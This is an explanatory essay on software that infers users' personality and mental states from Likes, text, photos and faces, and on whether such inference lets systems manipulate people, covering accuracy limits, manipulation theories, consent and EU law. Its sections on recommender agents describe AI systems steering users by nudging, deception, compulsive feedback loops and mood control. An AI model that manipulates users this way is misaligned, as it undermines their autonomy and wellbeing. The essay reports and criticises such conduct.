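# How machines infer users' mental states, and whether this enables manipulation

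## The question Burr and Cristianini asked in 2019, and the research behind it

Software can estimate things about a person's mind that the person never stated. A program might use the pages someone has "Liked" on Facebook to estimate how outgoing they are, or the wording of their posts to estimate whether they are depressed. Psychologists and computer scientists have built such programs since about 2005. Some estimate traits, such as extraversion, which stay fairly stable over time. Others estimate mental states, such as emotions, desires or an intention to buy, which can change within minutes. Both kinds of estimate are probabilistic inferences and can be wrong.

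Much of the interest in these inferences comes from the idea that they help whoever holds them influence people. How much they help does not depend only on their accuracy. A seller could know a customer's personality exactly and find no use for it, while a crude estimate might still be profitable when used on millions of customers.

*Can Machines Read our Minds?* (Burr and Cristianini, 2019) brought together 26 studies from research communities that had often worked independently. Recent news had prompted Christopher Burr and Nello Cristianini, both at the University of Bristol's Intelligent Systems Laboratory, to write it. MIT Technology Review had reported that smartphone use could predict scores on cognitive tests, and The Guardian had covered the Cambridge Analytica affair and psychological profiling in election campaigns. Facebook had filed a patent application in 2012 on inferring users'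 personalities from their activity. Burr and Cristianini wanted to document a trend and ask whether a system could use what it infers to steer its users; they did not attempt a systematic review.

### What they meant by reading a mind

The question in the title is loose, so Burr and Cristianini defined its words. A "machine" is an algorithm that gets better at a task by learning from data. The "mind" is a person's set of psychological constructs, which are the things that psychological tests and diagnoses are meant to measure, such as extraversion, intelligence and depression. To "read" a construct is to infer something about it, with some probability, from a sample of behavior. Any observed action by the user counts as a sample, including a Like, a typing rhythm or a path of eye movements.

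This definition leaves out the content of thoughts. A machine that reads minds in Burr and Cristianini's sense might conclude that someone scores high on neuroticism, but not what that person is worrying about. They asked only whether a machine can predict the result of a test without the person taking it. They took no position on whether the tests are any good or whether traits exist in the form psychologists describe. If a questionnaire measures a trait badly, a machine that perfectly predicts its results will measure the trait just as badly.

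Most of the studies use the same method. Researchers recruit a normative group, people whose test results and behavior are both known. For each member, they record a test score or diagnosis, P, and a behavioral trace, B. A learning algorithm then searches for a rule, M, that predicts P from B with as little error as possible across the group. The researchers apply M to someone who has left a trace but never took the test, to estimate the score that person would have got. They test M by holding back some members of the group during training and comparing the predictions for them with their real scores.

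Mathematicians call this an inverse problem because it involves inferring a hidden cause from its known effects, as when radiography software reconstructs a three-dimensional shape from a flat projection. Such problems often have no unique solution, since many different shapes could produce the same projection, and many different people could like the same band. Reaching an answer requires an added assumption, in this case that a stranger who behaves like certain members of the normative group will also score like them. That assumption is risky when the stranger comes from a different population.

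### From Likes to test scores

The best-known example used data from myPersonality, a Facebook application that let users take psychological tests and, if they agreed, share their profiles with researchers. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, used it to collect the Likes of 58,466 volunteers in the United States. The data formed a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 possible Likes. A cell held a 1 if the person had clicked that Like and a 0 otherwise. About 10 million cells held a 1, well under one percent of the total.

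A table that wide and that empty is hard to fit a model to. Kosinski and colleagues therefore applied singular value decomposition, a technique that finds groups of Likes that tend to occur together and describes each person by how far they follow each pattern. This cut 55,814 columns to 100 components (30 for a few attributes with less data). The rest was ordinary regression. To predict age, for instance, they fitted

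age = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

where the Cs are a person's 100 components and the βs are weights that the fitting procedure chooses. For yes-or-no attributes they used logistic regression, which outputs a probability.

They scored the numerical predictions by correlation (r), which runs from -1 to 1 and is 0 when two quantities have no linear relation. Predicted and actual age correlated at 0.75. For the traits of the five-factor model, psychology's standard description of personality, the correlations were 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion, 0.30 for both agreeableness and neuroticism, and 0.29 for conscientiousness. The correlation was 0.39 for intelligence, though only 1,350 people had taken that test, and 0.17 for satisfaction with life.

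Kosinski and colleagues described Likes as roughly as informative about openness as the personality test itself. When the same people answered the questionnaire twice, their two openness scores correlated at only 0.50. Likes predicted openness almost as well, with a correlation of 0.43. But the questionnaire had just 20 items for five traits, and 0.50 is a low standard for comparison. For the other traits, the correlation between Likes and test scores was about half the correlation between two sittings of the questionnaire.

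Few of the useful Likes referred directly to the trait they helped predict. Fewer than 5% of the users whom the study classed as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the predictions relied on many popular pages, such as "Britney Spears", that were each weak evidence. "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence, for no obvious reason. The University of Cambridge announced that the findings pointed to a possible revolution in psychological assessment. Later work has found effects of about the same size. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* summarizes two meta-analyses. One, by Azucar and colleagues, put the correlations between social media traces and the five traits at 0.29 to 0.40, and the other, from 2020, found an average near 0.3.

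Text needs a different kind of preparation, and many studies have used Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that dates from the early 1990s. Its dictionary sorts more than 6,400 words into categories such as pronouns or negative emotion, and the program reports the percentage of a text's words that fall into each category. The word "it", for example, counts as a function word, a pronoun and an impersonal pronoun. The percentages can then serve as B. They carry some information about mental states. Rude and colleagues found in 2004 that depressed students used first-person singular pronouns such as "I" more often in emotional writing than students who were not depressed.

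LIWC takes no account of context, irony, sarcasm or idiom. It scores "mad" as anger even in "mad about jazz". Burr and Cristianini expected large datasets to mitigate many of these weaknesses. That seems right for random miscounts, which cancel out, but not for systematic ones, since the program will misscore a habitually sarcastic writer in every post.

### The 26 studies

Burr and Cristianini sorted the studies into five groups. Five studies dealt with emotion and well-being. Hu and Flaxman collected 256,897 Tumblr posts tagged with one of 15 emotions, and their model identified the tag from the text and image 72% of the time. Hao and colleagues used posts and profile data from the Chinese service Sina Weibo to predict users' scores for positive and negative feeling. Their predictions correlated at 0.45 with the positive scores but only 0.27 with the negative ones.

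Besides the intelligence result from Likes, the review's aptitude group includes e-rater, an essay-grading program from the Educational Testing Service. Its grades were more consistent on retesting (0.60) than a single human grader's (0.50). The six studies of attitudes and orientations had mixed results. Boyd and colleagues tried to match the themes in people's writing to their scores on a values survey and found mostly weak relations.

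Five studies tried to infer personality, if a measure of curiosity counts. Besides the work on Likes, these included a study by Hoppe and colleagues, who had 42 students wear an eye tracker while they walked around campus and bought something at a shop. A classifier used the gaze data to sort the students into low, middle and high scorers on each trait. It did somewhat better than chance for four traits and worse than chance for openness.

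The last seven studies concerned disorders and conditions. De Choudhury and colleagues at Microsoft distinguished Twitter users who had high depression scores from those who had low scores, with about 70% accuracy. Nakai and colleagues recorded children naming pictures, and a classifier identified 81% of those with an autism diagnosis from the sound of their voices. Speech therapists who heard the recordings identified 54%.

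These results support answering yes to the question as Burr and Cristianini posed it, because machines can extract some information about many constructs from behavior. They are weaker evidence of what a website could learn. Several of the studies needed equipment that no website has, such as brain scanners, scalp electrodes or motion capture. In one of these studies, a system was up to 95% accurate at identifying the emotion a person acted out while walking, but only after training on that person's walk.

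### What the accuracy figures mean

The review reports each study's results in that study's own metric, such as a correlation or a percentage of correct answers, so a 0.7 in one study is not comparable with a 0.7 in the next. Some labels are also unreliable. Burr and Cristianini give "correlations (R2)" of 0.39 to 0.41 for values inferred from Reddit posts, but R² is the square of a correlation. The difference matters because 0.41 leaves 83% of the variance unexplained if it is a correlation and 59% if it is an R². For the autism study, they list a false-positive rate of 0.27 and a true-negative rate of 0.073, which cannot both be right because the two must add up to 1. The original studies are a safer source for these numbers.

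Even a correctly reported correlation is easy to overrate. Its square gives the share of variance that a linear fit explains, as *Toward Psychoinformatics* (2016) points out in discussing the Likes study. The correlation of 0.43 for openness therefore explains about 18% of the variance between people, and the 0.29 for conscientiousness about 8%. If the scores follow a bell curve, a model with a correlation of 0.43 will correctly identify the more open of two randomly chosen people about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That can be useful for sorting a large population into groups, but it is a poor basis for judging one person.

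For yes-or-no attributes, Kosinski and colleagues reported the AUC, which was 0.88 for distinguishing gay from straight men. They described this as correct discrimination "in 88% of cases", and Burr and Cristianini call it a prediction accuracy of 88%. But the figure means only that if one gay man and one straight man are drawn at random, the model gives the gay man the higher score 88% of the time. Outside the study, the model would not be given such pairs. Only 4.3% of the men in the sample counted as gay, so a rule that called every man straight would be right 95.7% of the time but have an AUC of 0.5, the same as guessing.

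Rarity matters even more once someone acts on a prediction. *Instagram photos reveal predictive markers of depression* (Reece and Danforth, 2017) compared 71 Instagram users who had a past diagnosis of depression with 95 who had none, using the 43,950 photographs in their accounts. Photographs from the depressed users tended to be bluer, darker and grayer. The best classifier, which assessed each day of a user's posts separately, flagged about 70% of the depressed cases (a recall of 0.697) and correctly passed over about 48% of the others (a specificity of 0.478). If the same rates held per person and someone ran the classifier on the general public, it would wrongly flag about 52% of the people without depression, who far outnumber those with it.

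*Fusing Visual, Textual and Connectivity Clues for Studying Mental Health* (2019) reports that depression affects 6.7% of Americans each year. Rounded to 7%, that is 70 people in every 1,000. Using photographs, the classifier flags 49 of these 70 people, along with 485 (52.2%) of the 930 who are not depressed. About 9% of the 534 people flagged are therefore depressed, compared with 7% of the whole group.

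Reece and Danforth reported a precision of 0.604, meaning that about 60% of the classifier's flags were right. That figure is higher than 9% only because depressed cases made up more than half of the observations in their sample. The difference in prevalence also undermines their comparison with family doctors. They noted that most of the classifier's positive results were correct, while more than half of general practitioners' depression diagnoses were false alarms. But only 21.9% of the patients in the studies of doctors were depressed. Those doctors recognized 42% of depressed patients and correctly ruled out depression in 81% of the rest. At a prevalence of 7%, about 14% of their depression diagnoses would be right, compared with 9% of the classifier's flags. The classifier would find more of the depressed people, but it would also flag half of everyone else.

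### New people, new data

All these figures come from tests on people drawn from the same pool as the training group. In *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, Cohen and Ruths (2013) tested the effect of changing the pool. Earlier work had reported accuracies above 90% in telling Republicans from Democrats, which they suspected was due to the choice of users. They built three groups: 397 politicians, 1,837 users who declared a side in their profiles, and 262 "modest" users who discussed politics without declaring one. Separate models trained and tested within each group were 91% accurate for the politicians, 84% for the declared partisans and 68% for the modest users.

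The 68% is weaker than it looks, because 157 of the modest users were Democrats and guessing "Democrat" every time would have scored 60%. These users were also not quite ordinary. They made up about 3% of an initial 10,000, and most of the others had posted too little about politics for anyone to label them. When Cohen and Ruths trained a model on one group and applied it to another, accuracy fell to between 54% and 72%. (Their introduction gives 11% for one such transfer, but their table of results contradicts this.) Most of the words that distinguish Republican senators from Democratic ones do not distinguish their voters.

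Software for recognizing emotion in faces had the same problem. In *Facial Expression Recognition Using Visual Saliency and Deep Learning*, Mavani, Raman and Miyapuram (2017) trained a neural network on a standard set of posed photographs. It was 95.71% accurate on pictures from that set that were held back from training, but Burr and Cristianini report that its accuracy fell to 65.39% on a different set. Mavani and colleagues took this second test as evidence that their results generalize. The network's accuracy on the second set was well above chance, but it got fewer than half of the angry and sad faces right.

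More varied photographs might fix that, but they would not answer an objection that the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and her colleagues published in 2019, the year of Burr and Cristianini's review. They argued that happiness cannot be confidently inferred from a smile alone, or anger from a scowl. The Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report* contrasted this conclusion with the growing use of such software in hiring and surveillance. Barrett told The Times, in *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019), that people scowl on average about 25% of the time when they are angry. A later article, Pocket's *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions*, puts the figure for people in urban cultures at about 35%, based on meta-analyses, and adds that people also scowl when they concentrate. Even software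 that detected every scowl would therefore miss most anger and sometimes mistake concentration for anger. High accuracy on posed photographs shows only that the software can tell which expression a person was posing.

Evidence since then has mostly supported Barrett's view. In 2021 *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photographs of actors who had posed in response to detailed scenarios. Of 13 categories of emotion, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderately reliable and specific facial expressions. Viewers' judgments also shifted when they read the scenario along with the photograph, so people also rely on context. However, the expressions were posed, and spontaneous ones may differ. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* takes a middle position.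 It holds that fear, anger, joy and some other emotions have an accompanying facial expression, while jealousy, envy and regret appear to have no distinctive one. Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, say the matter is still debated and urge researchers to study the whole body in motion.

The engineering problem also remains. *Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (2026), an audit of several facial emotion models on children, reports a gap and traces it to the models' final classification stage, not to the facial features extracted earlier. If that is right, retraining the final stage on children's faces could narrow the gap, but it would not help the models detect anger that never shows as a scowl.

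## The argument from inference to control, and the problem of consent

Burr and Cristianini argue across two papers that a program able to detect a user's state can choose its actions to suit that state, and so steer the user toward the program's goals. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) describes how software acts on people. The 2019 review adds what software can observe about them.

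### A program whose reward depends on the user

The 2018 paper is about "intelligent software agents", programs that model their surroundings, act to reach a goal and update the model from the results. Its main example is a recommender system, such as the software that picks videos on a website. The system offers a few videos, the user clicks on one or leaves, and the response affects what it offers next. Its designers set the goal, often to get as many clicks as possible, and that goal may not match the user's.

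Burr and colleagues model the program's choice with the standard formula for expected utility:

EU(a, sᵢ) = Σⱼ P(sⱼ | a, sᵢ) × U(a, sⱼ)

Here a is an action, such as showing a particular video, and sᵢ is the current state of the program's surroundings, including the user. Each sⱼ is a possible next state, such as the user clicking or leaving. P is the estimated probability of that state, given the action and the current state, and U is its value to the program. For each action, the program multiplies P by U for every possible next state and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. If a click is worth 1 and anything else 0, the total is the probability of a click.

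Knowledge of the user enters the calculation through sᵢ. A program that cannot distinguish anxious users from calm ones has to use the same click probabilities for both. If it can distinguish them, it can use separate probabilities, and the best video may differ between the groups. The inference improves the program's predictions without changing its goal, U.

An invented example shows how much inferring a trait might increase clicks. Suppose a site has two advertisements. Among users who are above the median in openness, 6% click on the first and 2% on the second, and among the rest the figures are reversed. Showing everyone the same advertisement gets clicks from 4% of users, while perfect knowledge of their openness would raise that to 6%. An inference as good as the one from Facebook Likes, with its correlation of 0.43, would put about 64% of people on the correct side of the median if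 scores follow a bell curve. The click rate would then be about 4.6%, which is 14% more clicks than showing everyone the same advertisement, even though the inference is wrong about more than a third of users. But if both groups responded to the advertisements in the same way, even perfect knowledge of their openness would not increase clicks.

### Trading, nudging, deception and coercion

Burr and colleagues distinguish four ways a program can get a user to take actions that earn the program a reward. One is trading, where the program offers something that benefits both sides. For example, a hotel site might ask whether a customer cares more about price or location and then list suitable rooms. The site serves the customer's preferences only to get a booking.

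Nudging influences people through their habits and mental shortcuts while leaving their options and the prices largely unchanged. A preselected option is a nudge because many people don't change it. A fitness tracker's reminder to get ready for a bedtime its wearer chose earlier is also a nudge, and it shows that nudges can help people do what they intended. The 2018 paper also counts psychological targeting as nudging, citing advertisements worded to suit the recipient's personality.

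Deception gives the user a false idea of what an option offers. Clickbait is the usual example. The reader clicks for information that isn't there, and the program still gets its reward. Coercion removes options or attaches conditions to them, as when a site makes people watch a promotional video before they can see what they came for.

Clickbait and compulsory videos work on nearly everyone, so inference should help most with trading and nudging, where the best action varies from person to person. A booking site that detects a customer's worry about money could use it to trade, by showing them cheaper rooms, or to nudge, by reminding them at the right moment that only two rooms are left.

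### How feedback could lead to compulsive use

Recommender systems seldom rely on people to say what they want. They treat a click as a sign of approval, which is easier to collect and does not interrupt anyone. But a click does not show why the person clicked, as Burr and colleagues point out, so the system cannot distinguish a video that someone values from one that they cannot resist.

They offer two pieces of evidence that the difference matters. In data from the campaign group Time Well Spent and the screen-time app Moment, people used Facebook for an average of 59 minutes a day, and 64% regretted it. But people who install a screen-time app may be unusually unhappy with their habits. The second piece of evidence is an experiment published in 2012 by Cristianini and two colleagues, who trained a model on pairs of "Top Stories" from the same news site on the same day, one popular and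 one less so, using only the headlines and short descriptions. When they used the preferences of the BBC's audience to rank 33 news outlets, the Daily Mirror, the Daily Mail and The Sun came out above the BBC. BBC readers may be unable to resist tabloid stories that they never went looking for, or they may choose a news site because they trust it and then click on its most entertaining headlines, with no loss of self-control.

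Compulsive use could develop if the program and the user each learn from the other. A user who enjoys something comes back more often. This gives the program more data on what brings them back, so its next selection is harder to leave. This is positive feedback, in which a change strengthens its own cause. By contrast, a search engine that answers a question produces negative feedback, because the user no longer needs it and leaves. Unpredictable rewards may make the loop stronger. Pulling down to refresh a phone's screen sometimes brings a new notification and sometimes nothing, much as a slot machine sometimes pays out.

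Burr and colleagues presented this as a possibility that needed research. One study they cite reported addictive use of Facebook, but it surveyed college students and adapted its criteria from those for substance dependence. Several reviews found the evidence inconclusive. Burr and colleagues were equally cautious about a similar loop in which people read ever more extreme articles and the program recommends more of them. Political polarization in the United States had grown most among the groups least likely to use the internet, which is hard to explain if recommendations are the main cause.

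### Four uses of an inferred state

A thermostat repeatedly measures the temperature and turns the heating on or off in response. The 2018 paper dealt with the action in such a loop, and the 2019 review covered the measurement. Burr and Cristianini then listed four possible uses of an inferred trait or mental state: diagnosis, prediction, persuasion and control.

Diagnosis can help doctors, but an insurer, employer or gambling site might also want to know who is depressed. Prediction estimates what a person will do, such as buy a product, vote for a candidate or default on a loan. Neither diagnosis nor prediction acts on the person directly, although a decision based on them may lead to someone losing a job. Persuasion uses the inference to steer behavior, for instance when an app detects heavy phone use and reminds the user to take a break. Control targets the mental state itself. A program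 would measure someone's mood continuously and keep acting to move it in a chosen direction. Burr and Cristianini called this use speculative and thought it could bring large benefits for well-being as well as dangers.

### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

Their example of attempted control is an experiment on Facebook's own users. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, altered what 689,003 people saw in their News Feeds for one week in January 2012. They hid a share of friends' posts containing a positive word from some people, and a share of those containing a negative word from others. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden on any given viewing, depending on the user's ID number. Two control groups lost a comparable share of posts at random. About 155,000 people in each of the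 four groups posted during the week. The word-counting program LIWC identified the emotional posts and measured the emotional words that people wrote themselves.

Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts lowered negative words by 0.07 points and raised positive ones by 0.06. The two larger effects had a Cohen's d of 0.02, which means that the groups differed by a fiftieth of a standard deviation. If one person were drawn at random from the group with fewer positive posts and one from its control group, the first would use the smaller share of positive words about 50.6% of the time, assuming a bell curve. The other two effects had reported values of 0.008 and 0.001. (The 0.001 is probably a misprint, since the test statistic printed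 beside it implies about 0.01.)

The experiment is good evidence that changing which posts people see can slightly change what they write. It is less certain that the experiment changed how they felt, because LIWC only counts words. Kramer and colleagues argued that people were not merely imitating their friends, since hiding negative posts also increased the use of positive words.

The experiment does not support the claim that inferring a user's state makes influence more effective. The researchers assigned people by ID number and did not estimate anyone's mood before deciding which posts to hide. The program also did not adjust the feed in response to what people wrote, so this was not control as Burr and Cristianini define it. A test of their claim would have to compare messages chosen using an inference with messages chosen without one.

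In the same experiment, however, people who saw fewer positive posts wrote only 96.7% as many words as the control group, a much larger effect than any change in the kind of words they used. A program rewarded for activity could learn from this that positive posts keep people writing, and show more of them, without estimating any user's mood.

### Steering without a model of the mind

Many systems work this way, and the 2018 paper describes several. Collaborative filtering recommends whatever people with similar histories liked, and needs no information about what the items contain. A bandit algorithm tries several options and gradually favors the ones that get the best response. Google chose the color of its links by testing 41 shades of blue on users, without needing a theory of why one did better. Such methods can estimate an action's reward directly from past results, and the user's "state"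 may be only a list of earlier clicks.

Burr and Cristianini partly anticipated this. They suggested that programs might find new ways of grouping people that no psychologist has named and that predict behavior better than the established traits. That saves a weaker version of their argument, which is that information about how users differ helps a program steer them, whether or not it corresponds to anything a psychological test measures. But if so, a program's accuracy at predicting test scores is a poor guide to how well it can influence people. A site that already has years of someone's clicks may gain nothing from learning that they are extraverted. Named traits should be more useful where there is little feedback to learn from, as with a new customer or a voter whose ballot is secret, or where human copywriters need a description of their audience.

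Inaccurate inference is a separate problem. Burr and Cristianini warn that when a program tries to control a state, a small error in estimating that state can produce large swings, especially where there is positive feedback. They compare this to reversing a trailer, where a slight misjudgment quickly grows. In one of their examples, a system wrongly detects positive emotions in people with depression, who then do not receive treatment they need.

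How much such errors matter depends on the use. In the example of the two advertisements, the site gained more clicks from correct guesses than it lost from wrong ones. A program that keeps adjusting one person's mood can't offset its errors with successes on other people, and its earlier mistakes affect the state it must act on next. Inferences of the accuracy found so far are therefore better suited to persuading crowds than to controlling individuals, though a failed attempt to control someone's mood can still hurt them.

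### When influence is manipulation

None of this settles when steering someone is wrong. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. It distinguishes this from persuasion, which openly offers reasons or incentives, and from coercion, which leaves a person no acceptable alternative. The 2018 paper uses "persuasion" more broadly, to include nudging. People who face a threat still understand their situation and decide how to respond, whereas manipulated people do not know what is influencing them and so lose part of the authorship of their own decisions.

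Manipulative practices also tend to exploit weaknesses in how people decide and to target individuals, but on this account only hiddenness is essential. Targeting makes manipulation worse because it lets the manipulator fit the method to the person. Inference therefore affects how effective and worrying manipulation is, but manipulation can occur without it.

Susser and colleagues' clearest case comes from 2017, when an Australian newspaper, citing a leaked Facebook document, reported that Facebook could detect when users as young as fourteen felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure", and that advertisers could target them at those moments. Facebook denied offering tools to target people by their emotional state. Susser and colleagues consider such targeting manipulative beyond doubt and leave open only whether Facebook engaged in it. They are more lenient toward Uber's practice of assigning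 drivers their next ride before the current one ends. It pressures drivers to keep working, but they can see what is going on.

In their view, the harm is to autonomy, the capacity to make one's own choices for one's own reasons. In a companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they consider this harm deeper than any financial loss. It can occur even when the person benefits. Suppose your friends know you want to drink less and secretly arrange for you to come across articles about the calories in alcohol. You may be glad of the result and still feel manipulated when you find out. Burr and colleagues likewise treat autonomy and benefit as separate questions. A default setting might leave someone better off while taking the decision away from them, whereas a prompt to stop and think before sending an angry email could give them more control over what they do.

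In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) rejects the idea that manipulation has to be hidden. A guilt trip can be obvious and still be manipulative. Susser and colleagues argued that if you recognize a guilt trip and cannot resist it, you have been coerced, and if you could have resisted, you gave in to a bad reason. That seems strained, since few people would describe a sulking relative as coercing them. Klenk instead proposes that manipulation is careless influence. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (Zard, 2024) quotes his definition, under which manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something and disregard whether their method reveals any reasons for it.

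The choice between these accounts matters for software that learns from clicks. Susser and colleagues require the hiding to be intentional. If a recommender finds by trial and error that lonely people click more at midnight, nobody may have intended to hide anything, or even know about the pattern. Klenk's account covers this case but is perhaps too broad. Selecting only for clicks ignores whether users have good reasons to click, so a program that does this would count as manipulative even when it recommends a film that someone was hoping to find. Zard combines the two accounts. He defines manipulation as a successful, intentional attempt to influence someone in which the influencer either meant some aspect to stay hidden or disregarded the fact that it was hidden. Under this definition, a company would be answerable for a hidden effect that it did not plan but also did not look for, while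 open recommendations would not count as manipulation.

### Consent and trust

Most of the methods in the 2019 review would work on people who do not know about them or who object. Burr and Cristianini argue that how much consent matters depends on how an inference is used. People may not much mind if a site uses it to choose an advertisement, but they are likely to mind a great deal if the site tries to control their mood. The distinction is reasonable, but the reported targeting of unhappy teenagers shows that choosing an advertisement can be serious too.

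Consent also requires people to have some idea of what they are agreeing to. Burr and Cristianini cite a 2018 Vanderbilt University study in which an idle Android phone sent about 900 data samples to Google's servers in 24 hours. The researchers could not work out from Google's privacy policies everything that the company collected. Even a full list would not have been enough for informed consent, because people cannot foresee what their data will reveal. Nobody who liked "Curly Fries" on Facebook could have guessed that it would count as evidence of intelligence. Companies can also apply new methods to old data and draw conclusions that were impossible when the user agreed to its collection.

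The Facebook experiment shows how weak a form of consent a general agreement can be. Kramer and colleagues wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy. Cornell University, where two of them worked, had decided that its rules on human research did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. According to *Emotional Contagion*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, there was an outcry after publication over the lack of any further consent and of meaningful outside review. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the federal rules on research. But he expressed concern that its practices might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

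People are more willing to accept a test that appears to measure what it is supposed to, a quality psychologists call face validity. A question about parties looks relevant to extraversion in a way that a record of eye movements does not. Job applicants might resent an employer who judged them by their gaze, even if the method predicted performance well. They would also find the result hard to dispute, because they could not point to an answer the employer had misunderstood.

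### What European law covers

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Its recital 32, which Burr and Cristianini quote, requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". But consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data. Another is a company's "legitimate interests". The GDPR has stricter rules for some kinds of data, such as data about health, political opinions and sexual orientation. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that these rules extend to information that reveals such things indirectly. They may therefore cover an inference that someone is depressed, but they don't list extraversion as a protected category.

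Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that the GDPR gives people much less control over what companies infer about them than over the data they hand over. They proposed a new right, with no general equivalent in the GDPR, covering hard-to-verify inferences that are intrusive or could damage a person's reputation. A company would have to explain in advance why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to its purpose and whether the method is reliable. The person could then challenge the result. The depression classifier for Instagram photographs would have difficulty meeting the reliability requirement, since most of its flags in the general public would be wrong.

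The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates some uses of inference directly. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behavior, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A technique that a program discovered by trial and error may not count as "purposefully" manipulative. A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely. Advertisements aimed at unhappy fourteen-year-olds could fall under it because of the children's age, but an adult's neuroticism or passing low mood is not a listed vulnerability.

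The Act also prohibits systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit this ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and typing rhythms. An employer may not use a camera to judge whether staff are angry, but the ban does not cover software that infers the same thing from the wording of their emails.

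## Tests of whether psychological targeting persuades, 2017 to 2026

Inference helps only if different people respond best to different messages and the system can tell those people apart. Even then, the gain can be much smaller than in the example of the two advertisements.

Suppose a shop has two equally common types of customer and has written a message for each. People buy 2.4% of the time when the message matches their type and 2.0% of the time when it doesn't. If the shop sends everyone the same message, half of the customers get the matching one and 2.20% buy. If the shop can sort customers with 65% accuracy, the rate becomes

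0.65 × 2.4% + 0.35 × 2.0% = 2.26%

and perfect sorting would raise it to 2.40%. The imperfect sorting brings in 600 extra buyers per million people. That could be worth a lot to a large advertiser, although it changes what only 6 people in every 10,000 do.

The size of the benefit also depends on the comparison. Matched messages sell 20% more than mismatched ones, but a shop that knew nothing about its customers would not send them all the wrong message. Compared with sending everyone the same message, perfect sorting sells 9% more, and sorting that is right 65% of the time sells less than 3% more. A study that compares matched messages only with mismatched ones can therefore report a large effect even when the practical gain is small.

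### Advertisements matched to Facebook Likes

Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, ran three advertising campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook let advertisers select people by their Likes but not by their personality, so the researchers used the myPersonality data to calculate the average personality of the people behind each Like. They then picked ten Likes from each end of the scale. For example, "Stargate" and "Computers" marked introverts, and "Making People Laugh" marked extraverts. The researchers thus inferred each person's personality from a single Like, which is a crude method.

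The largest campaign advertised a beauty retailer to about 3.1 million women. The researchers wrote some ads for extraverts and others for introverts, and showed both kinds to both groups. Women who saw matching ads made 238 purchases, while a similar number who saw mismatched ads made 152. The purchase rate was 54% higher with matching ads, but matching had no effect on clicks.

The best single choice for the campaign would have been to show everyone the ads for introverts, which sold to 13.6 women per 100,000 across the two audiences. The matched ads sold to 15.1 per 100,000, or 11% more. All of this gain came from the extraverted audience, who made 117 purchases after seeing the ads for extraverts and 90 after seeing the ads for introverts, a difference that chance could explain.

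A campaign for a crossword app matched its ads to people's openness. It reached 84,176 people, and matching raised clicks by 38% and installations by 31%. But the ad for less open people worked well on everyone. Among highly open people, 0.54% installed the app after seeing it, compared with 0.48% after seeing the ad meant for them, so the advertiser could have shown everyone that ad without losing installations.

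Only the campaign for a puzzle game compared a tailored ad with a generic one. The game's likely players were mostly introverted, so the researchers tested the company's usual copy, which promised "intense action", against a gentler text that began "Phew! Hard day?" The gentler text got 30% more clicks and 15% more installations. Because the campaign had only one audience, it is hard to know whether the text did better because it suited these players or because it would appeal more to anyone, although Matz and colleagues report other evidence that general appeal does not fully explain the result. Their headline figures, up to 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases, come from comparisons with mismatched ads.

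Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook had not assigned people to the ads at random. An advertiser chooses an audience, but Facebook's software selects who in that audience sees each ad, and it favors people who seem likely to respond. People who saw a matching ad may therefore have already been more likely to buy. Matz and colleagues replied that this was highly unlikely to explain their results. Showing both ads to both audiences rules out some other explanations, such as one audience buying more whichever ad it sees, but Facebook's software could still have chosen different members of the same audience for each ad. In the crossword campaign, 18,210 of the less open people saw the matching ad and only 8,926 saw the other.

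Later research supports the objection. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) warns that advertising platforms' own comparison tests, unlike randomized experiments, do not support causal conclusions, because two ads may reach different kinds of people. *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, 2026) found that an ad's wording could shift its delivery toward the intended audience by up to 8% without any instruction to target that audience.

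### What investigators found about Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had already promoted this kind of targeting to campaigns. The US Federal Trade Commission found in 2019 that the firm had obtained Facebook data by deception. A personality app told users it would not collect identifying information, but it collected their Facebook IDs and data about tens of millions of their friends. The firm's partners estimated personality scores from Likes and matched the scores to voter records.

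The UK's Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, reported in 2020 that Cambridge Analytica had mostly used well-known methods and widely available technology. Its models had some success with people whose data had trained them, but were probably much less accurate for others. Some staff privately doubted the firm's public claims. She also found no evidence that the firm had worked on the Brexit referendum beyond some early inquiries.

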